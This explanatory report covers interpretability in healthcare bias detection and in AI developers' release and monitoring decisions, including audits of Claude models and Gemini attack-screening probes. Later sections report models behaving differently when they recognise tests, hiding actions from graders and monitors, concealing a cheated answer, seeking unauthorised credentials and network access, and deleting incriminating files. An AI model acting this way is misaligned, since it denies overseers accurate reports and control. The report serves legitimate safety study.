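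The same team tested whether gender or race affected how high the model ranked the correct diagnosis. The average difference was 0.24 places for gender and 0.08 for race. Both were statistically significant, but each came from a single patient case, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem occurs.

### Finding a bias and removing it

In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used existing SAEs on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They first had to relabel the features for medical text. For example, one feature labeled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements in hospital notes.

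The researchers then searched for features that predicted whether a patient was Black or white, although only 4.3 per cent of the notes mentioned race. In each model, the most predictive feature responded to "African American". In the smaller model, it also responded to conditions that are more common in Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. But in both models, it responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment too. The models' answers alone would not have revealed so directly that the models associated these with Black patients.

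Ahsan and Wallace tested whether the feature affected the answers by strengthening it while asking the models, for each of 500 summaries, whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The results show that the association can influence a model's answers. But they exaggerate how much an ordinary mention of race would do so, because the researchers chose the strength partly for producing many "yes" answers.

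None of the written explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, the reasons given for the model's new answer were stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. A doctor who checked the written reasoning would have found no sign of the real cause. This is good evidence that tools for examining a model's internals can reveal something that its written reasoning leaves out.

Removing the bias was harder. In the simple task of inventing patients, switching off the race feature worked better than an instruction to avoid stereotypes:

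| Condition | Black patients before | With the instruction | With the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The researchers then turned to more realistic tasks, in which the models assessed a patient's risk from a hospital summary or decided whether to give pain medication. They compared answers for the same patient described as Black and as white, using

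bias = (score for "yes" − score for "no") when Black − (score for "yes" − score for "no") when white

All five combinations of model and task showed a significant difference, but it did not always disadvantage Black patients. The smaller model was more likely to give them pain medication.

Switching off seven race-related features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one made no difference in three of the five combinations. In the other two, it reduced the bias by only 0.05 (from 0.51) and 0.03 (from 0.18). Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the bias in four of the five, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected, biasing the model against white patients.

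The internal method worked better on the artificial task, but the prompt worked better on the realistic ones, which matter more to a hospital. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that on realistic tasks, many parts of the model mix information about race with clinical concepts. Switching off all of those concepts could damage the medical advice, while leaving them on could preserve the bias. Basu and colleagues suggest that steering several layers at once might overcome such problems, but Ahsan and Wallace switched off race features in five layers and found no improvement.

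They describe their results as mixed. They think SAEs may help identify a model's reliance on race, but that steering may reduce it only marginally in realistic tasks. Wallace was similarly cautious in the abstract of his 2025 talk *What (if anything) can interpretability do for healthcare?*, writing that it is "unclear" how far these methods offer actionable insights in realistic tasks. But he also said, in Northeastern University's *New research decodes hidden bias in health care LLMs*, that safe use of language models in health care probably requires better methods of interpreting them.

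Detection could still lead to a correction if doctors who spot biased behaviour have the model retrained on different data, as Ahsan suggests in the same article. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) combines detection and correction in a method that inserts SAEs into a clinical model, suppresses features that seem to be artefacts of the notes, and fine-tunes the model to predict whether patients will die within 30 days of leaving hospital. In one example, suppressing the artefacts corrected a false alarm while preserving the clinical evidence. This shows that the approach can work, but a hospital would need to know how many predictions it improved and how many it made worse.

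### Flagging messages for a person to review

A probe can be useful even if nobody can steer the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using one as an independent monitor that flags messages for human review, but they did not test this. The model's advice would stay the same, and a nurse would decide what to do about the flagged messages.

Suppose a clinic receives 1,000 messages, of which 6 per cent contain a hazard, the same share as in Basu's real messages. A probe with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 95 per cent would catch 54 of the 60 hazards and raise 47 false alarms among the 940 harmless messages. A nurse would then review 101 messages, 53 per cent of which contain a hazard. At two minutes per message, the review would take less than three and a half hours, compared with about 33 hours for all 1,000.

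The assumed sensitivity and specificity are close to the lowest values consistent with the probe's accuracy on the 400 cases. But real messages may be harder, and small changes in the assumptions make a large difference:

| Assumptions | Hazards caught | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 54 of 60 | 47 | 53% |
| Specificity of 85% | 54 of 60 | 141 | 28% |
| Sensitivity of 60% | 36 of 60 | 47 | 43% |
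| Hazards in 1% of messages | 9 of 10 | about 50 | 15% |

The number of hazards the probe catches also overstates what it adds, because the model's own advice already catches some of them. By the refined count, Qwen missed 27 per cent of hazards, which would be about 16 of 60. The probe adds 10 detections if its own six misses are all among these, and 16 if Qwen catches all six. A clinic should therefore count how many of the model's misses the probe flags.

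Flagging messages for a nurse to review avoids some of the difficulties with steering. A false alarm takes a few minutes of the nurse's time but does not change the advice anyone else receives. The clinic can also adjust the threshold to suit its staff, whereas stronger steering may alter answers in unintended ways. But the nurse still has to recognise the hazard, and flags could make her less careful with unflagged messages.

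### A trial of flags

A randomised trial could test whether flags protect patients. Clinicians would handle incoming messages with draft advice from the same language model, and the researchers would randomly assign them to one of three groups:

- The first group sees the draft advice with no flags.
- The second also sees flags from a probe on the model's activations.
- The third sees identical-looking flags from a second language model that reads the message and the draft.

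The third group is essential because a flag might help just by telling a busy clinician to look again. If both kinds of flag worked equally well, a clinic without access to the model's activations could use the second model, though the probe might need less compute. To make the comparison fair, the researchers should set both thresholds in advance to produce about the same number of flags, and put as much effort into the second model's prompt as into the probe. Before the trial, they could also test a simple text classifier on stored messages. If it matched the probe, as the result at layer 0 suggests it might, it would belong in the trial too.

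The main outcome should be the number of harmful errors that remain uncorrected when the clinician finishes with a message. Physicians who don't know which group a message came from would identify these errors. They would have to review unflagged messages too, or the trial would miss the errors that the flags had missed. They would also need to review messages promptly, because they might find a patient who was still in danger. The researchers should separately measure how often clinicians changed correct advice to wrong advice, how long they took, and how many patients they sent to hospital unnecessarily.

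Such a trial would have to be large because uncorrected errors are uncommon. Suppose the model misses 16 hazards per 1,000 messages and clinicians without flags notice half of them, leaving 8 uncorrected errors. If flags halved this to 4, the trial would need about 5,800 messages in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Distinguishing a probe that leaves 4 errors from a second model that leaves 3 would take about 55,000 messages per group. Messages handled by the same clinician are not fully independent, so a real trial would need more.

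Researchers could begin with a smaller experiment on stored cases, as Jabbour's team did with X-rays, and include many more hazards than a clinic normally sees. This would show whether clinicians act on correct flags and reject false ones. But people who meet a hazard in every third message are likely to stay alert, so the experiment could not show whether they would still read flags carefully after months in which half the flags were wrong.

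## Whether interpretability has informed real release and monitoring decisions

AI developers already use evidence from inside their models when deciding whether to release a model and which requests to block, although the trial of flags is only a proposal. Most public information about this practice comes from the developers.

### A rehearsal with a planted goal

Anthropic rehearsed such an audit in the exercise that Amodei cites. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them. The model also exploited biases it had encountered only in the documents, which suggests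 it had learned a general goal and not just a list of habits.

Four teams who did not know the goal then had three days to find it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and it failed.

This is good evidence that auditors with enough access can find a hidden goal, but weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the data contained the suspicious documents that Google DeepMind later pointed out. A fifth team with the weights but no data would have made the comparison more informative. In AuditBench, where the investigating agent had only chat and one extra tool, black-box tools helped more than internal ones.

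### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Later in 2025, Anthropic audited the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes this as the first such audit of a leading model that the company knew of.

The company's behavioural tests had become hard to interpret. Some were honeypots, invented situations in which a model could get away with something unethical. In one, the model learns that a compliance scan may expose its misconduct, and that it could delete the incriminating files during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 did not misbehave in any of 100 such cases, but over 80 per cent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. Discarding those runs might not have solved the problem, because the model might have recognised the other tests without saying so.

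The team first trained an SAE and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the honeypots, a feature labelled "fake or suspicious content" had grown more than any other. The team then chose 14 directions that might represent the recognition of tests. Ten were SAE features, and four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one that describes an AI undergoing testing and one that describes an AI having a conversation. The researchers steered the model away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests:

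| Test set | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with steering | Older model (Claude Sonnet 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 research sabotage cases | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

Misbehaviour in the audit rose from 0 to roughly 8 per cent for the direction with the largest effect, while most of the other 13 directions produced between 0 and 5 per cent. People often summarise the audit by the 8 per cent figure, but choosing the highest of 14 results tends to exaggerate the effect. The figure is also imprecise, because if 8 of 100 runs go wrong, the true rate could be from about 4 to 15 per cent.

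Steering along ten random SAE features at the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so the effect was probably not just general damage to the model. However, Anthropic could not rule out that its directions mixed test recognition with ethical behaviour, so that steering weakened both. The steered model deleted the incriminating files without writing any reasoning about it, which might mean that steering had impaired its thinking.

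The team also looked for the same link without steering, in 1,000 runs of an earlier version of the model. Among runs where the model didn't mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. Recognising tests therefore seems to explain a small part of why the model behaved well in some runs and badly in others.

The audit makes it likely that the 0 per cent figure was too low, and that the model behaved well in tests partly because it recognised them. It doesn't provide a rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use, because honeypots are designed to tempt a model and nobody outside the laboratory uses the steered version. When the model misbehaved, it mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios rather than pursuing a hidden goal, which is somewhat reassuring. In one automated test, however, the steered model ran a mine and treated the poisoning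 of people downstream as a manageable trade-off.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and described it as very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. The audit supported this decision, because even the steering that increased misalignment most left the model no more misaligned than its predecessors. But the company did not say what result would have stopped the release. Its main practical conclusion was that tests need to be more realistic, since even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough.

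A medical chatbot might also handle invented emergencies more carefully than real messages because the invented ones look like a test. A supplier with access to the activations could use similar steering to check whether this inflates the chatbot's scores.

### What outsiders found in Sonnet 4.5

Two outside organisations tested early versions of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic published the summaries they wrote. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that the model mentioned being tested in 16.6 per cent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1. When the institute asked it directly to tell tests from real use, the model did about as well as earlier models. Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be more likely to think about tests than earlier models without being better at spotting them.

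Apollo Research found that the model referred unambiguously to being tested 58 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo observed no strategic deception in its tests but could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained this.

Both organisations confirmed that the model often recognised tests. Neither reported repeating the steering experiment, so Anthropic is the only source for the figure of 8 per cent.

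How much the model's recognition of tests matters is disputed. *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that it is not the main reason for the model's better safety results, because the model also improved in situations that could easily occur in real use and that it could not have identified as tests. Checking for improvement in such situations is useful because it requires no access to the model's internals.

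Anthropic chose not to report full results from one set of tests of its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's output often included statements that it was being tested. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company as saying that it did not trust the tests to represent behaviour in real situations. This decision affected what the public learned about the model, but it was based mainly on the model's output rather than its activations.

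### Claude Mythos Preview

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, describes a much wider use of interpretability. Anthropic gave the model only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity, because the company worried about what attackers could do with it, not because of interpretability findings. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers by itself.

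Interpretability did contribute to an earlier decision about whether to let staff use the model widely. Anthropic kept the model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a team examined it, which the company had not done with previous models. The team ran about a dozen kinds of check. In one, it repeated automated behavioural tests while steering the model away from recognising them as tests. The team found no evidence of coherent harmful goals and recommended going ahead, and research leaders then lifted the block.

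The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic discovered later by monitoring the model in internal use. The company attributes this to the short time, the small group of testers and a lack of long working sessions. It still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it. A hospital that tests a chatbot for a day before a pilot could easily miss rare errors too, since they tend to appear only after many long conversations.

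Interpretability had a more direct effect on how Anthropic trained the model. The company set up a monitor that worked as follows:

1. Researchers chose concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, and found SAE features that represented them.
2. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and flagged those in which a feature was more active than in 99 per cent of a comparison set.
3. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it.
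4. People read the most concerning transcripts that remained.

In one flagged transcript, an exercise required the model to delete some files. A bug left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead, and a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. The solution was valid, but rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic says it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed. It never trained the model against the features themselves, which could have taught the model to hide the signal.

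Anthropic used a simpler method to find what it calls its most notable problem in training. Researchers had another Claude model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts and rate the summaries. In about 0.05 per cent of training episodes, the model being trained had tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet. Anthropic does not say how many problems the features revealed that the summaries missed, so it is hard to tell how much the internal monitor added.

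### Reading intentions from features

Anthropic also used features to investigate particular incidents. In one, researchers told an early version of Mythos Preview not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model ran an overly broad search, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted that answer without saying where it came from, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion.

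No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, but features associated with cheating became strongly active once it saw the answer. This suggests that the search was accidental but the concealment was deliberate, so a developer might fix the first problem with better access controls and the second with different training. But the model had also written that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so anyone reading its reasoning could have noticed the concealment.

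The labels were a less reliable guide to changing the model's behaviour. In another incident, the model searched a computer's memory for passwords and similar credentials that it had not been given. Strongly suppressing a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made this less likely, but so did amplifying it, which often led the model to refuse the task. The researchers also struggled to use features to explain how training had changed such behaviour. In some cases, they used an ordinary text search to trace it to particular training data.

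Anthropic checked whether Mythos Preview recognised tests without saying so, using a tool that puts the model's activations into words. It found signs of recognition in about 29 per cent of test conversations, but in only seven of about 2,700 model turns from ordinary internal coding work. Anthropic considered the 29 per cent rate low enough, in combination with other evidence, to trust its assessment of the model.

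Here an internal measurement helped justify a safety judgement, but the measurement is uncertain. Anthropic warns that the tool's output can include made-up details, and its results agreed only weakly with those of a probe the company built for the same purpose. The card gives no such figure for earlier models, so readers cannot tell from it whether the problem was growing.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to Anthropic, interpretability analyses indicate that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This would be evidence against a simple misunderstanding, which was the correct explanation in Gemini's shutdown case. It doesn't alone establish how often the actions will happen or how much damage they will do.

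### When written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Evidence from a model's internals becomes more valuable when people can learn less from what the model writes. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, had become harder to monitor.

In an experiment described in the Sonnet 4.5 card, researchers told the model to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task at the same time, while a second model watched for suspicious behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 completed both tasks undetected 1.5 per cent of the time when the second model could read its reasoning, and 43 per cent of the time when the reasoning was hidden. This shows that a monitor can depend heavily on readable reasoning. The figures don't measure how often Sonnet 4.5 would deceive people by choice, because it was following instructions.

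Anthropic had no good test of whether Sonnet 4.5's reasoning was faithful, because its earlier tests relied on subtle misbehaviour that newer models rarely show. Late in evaluating Mythos Preview, the company discovered oversights that could have led it to overestimate how reliable that model's reasoning was. In a few training episodes, it also found internal signs that the model was considering how a grader would score its work, although the written reasoning did not mention this. In one episode, the model seemed to be working out how to hide certain actions from the grader.

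These findings are a good argument for collecting evidence from activations, but that evidence doesn't become more accurate when a model's reasoning becomes less readable. In the earlier example of two independent safeguards, a probe and a program that reads the reasoning together missed 6 per cent of hazardous answers. If less readable reasoning causes the program to miss 60 per cent instead of 20, the two together miss 18 per cent, and the developer depends more on a probe that is no more accurate than before.

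### Probes that screen requests to Gemini

The best-documented commercial use of activations is a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed probes Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Such a monitor informs a decision on every request it screens, whereas an audit happens once or a few times per model.

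The researchers chose probes mainly because they cost little to run. Checking every request with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of the service, while they estimate that their probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

Ordinary probes failed on long requests. A simple linear probe gives each token a score and averages the scores. Suppose a request contains 990 harmless tokens that score −1 each and a 10-token attack whose tokens score 5 each. The average is

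(990 × −1 + 10 × 5) / 1,000 = −0.94

so the request looks harmless. On real test data, this kind of probe missed 99 per cent of attacks in long requests. The new design calculates a weighted average for every run of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest one, which in the example is 5. A supplier might need something similar to find one remark about suicide in a long medical record.

Taking the highest score has its own risk, because a long text offers many chances for a false alarm. One of the probes that used single highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82 per cent of harmless long requests. The version that the researchers selected balanced the two errors better. The table compares it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that they prompted to do the same job:

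| Error | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged harmless coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flagged harmless questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks with known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks that another model had hidden in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
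| Weighted error on all tests | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on an everyday request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. By this measure the probe is slightly worse than both Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21 per cent), although according to a caption in the paper it performs better than language models. It is clearly better than the simple linear probe (6.18 per cent).

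Combining the probe with Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, with about 8 per cent of cases going to Flash. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends the uncertain cases to Flash. The researchers also report that a combination of this kind can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of uncertainty overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

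The second check matters because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are attacks. At its rates for short attacks and harmless coding requests, the probe would catch about 91 attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms, so only about 1 in 80 flagged requests would be an attack. Blocking every flagged request would annoy many ordinary programmers.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor. This matters less in a hospital, because patients rarely try to hide an emergency. But the probe's errors also varied greatly between kinds of attack, which is a reason to test a medical probe on each kind of hazard separately.

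The error rates come from Google DeepMind's own test sets and don't show how many attacks the deployed probes have stopped. The study is still stronger evidence than a typical product announcement, because it compares the probes with good alternatives and reports where the probes fail. The probes don't explain why Gemini would answer a request in a particular way, so the study supports using activations to flag attacks more than it supports reverse-engineering models.

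Goodfire says the Japanese internet company Rakuten uses Goodfire's SAE-based probes to detect personal data in users' messages. It claims the probes are more accurate than asking the same underlying model directly and much cheaper than using a large language model. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, so a hospital that wanted to use the probes to remove patients' names would need to test them on its own messages.

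### What outsiders can check

None of these accounts describes a release that a developer stopped or delayed because of interpretability, though developers may not publish such cases. In the publicly known cases, interpretability has helped developers clear models for use, fix problems in training and filter requests.

Outside evaluators could test some of this without special access by sending disguised attacks to Gemini and counting how many it answers, although they might not know whether the probe or another safeguard had blocked the rest. To repeat the steering experiments, they would need a way to alter the activations of Anthropic's models, which the company's ordinary customers don't have. External groups, including government organisations, did test Mythos Preview before its release. Behavioural tests by some of these groups gave a useful warning that it was more than twice as likely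 as earlier models to continue sabotaging its safeguards if someone had already written the first steps into the conversation.

Even careful developers can describe their checks inaccurately. Anthropic (2026) published a separate assessment of the risks from Mythos Preview on 7 April and revised it three days later. One revision clarified that the company had tried to defeat only one key component of its monitoring system. To its credit, Anthropic itself disclosed the change, but readers of the first version could not easily have discovered how limited the test had been.
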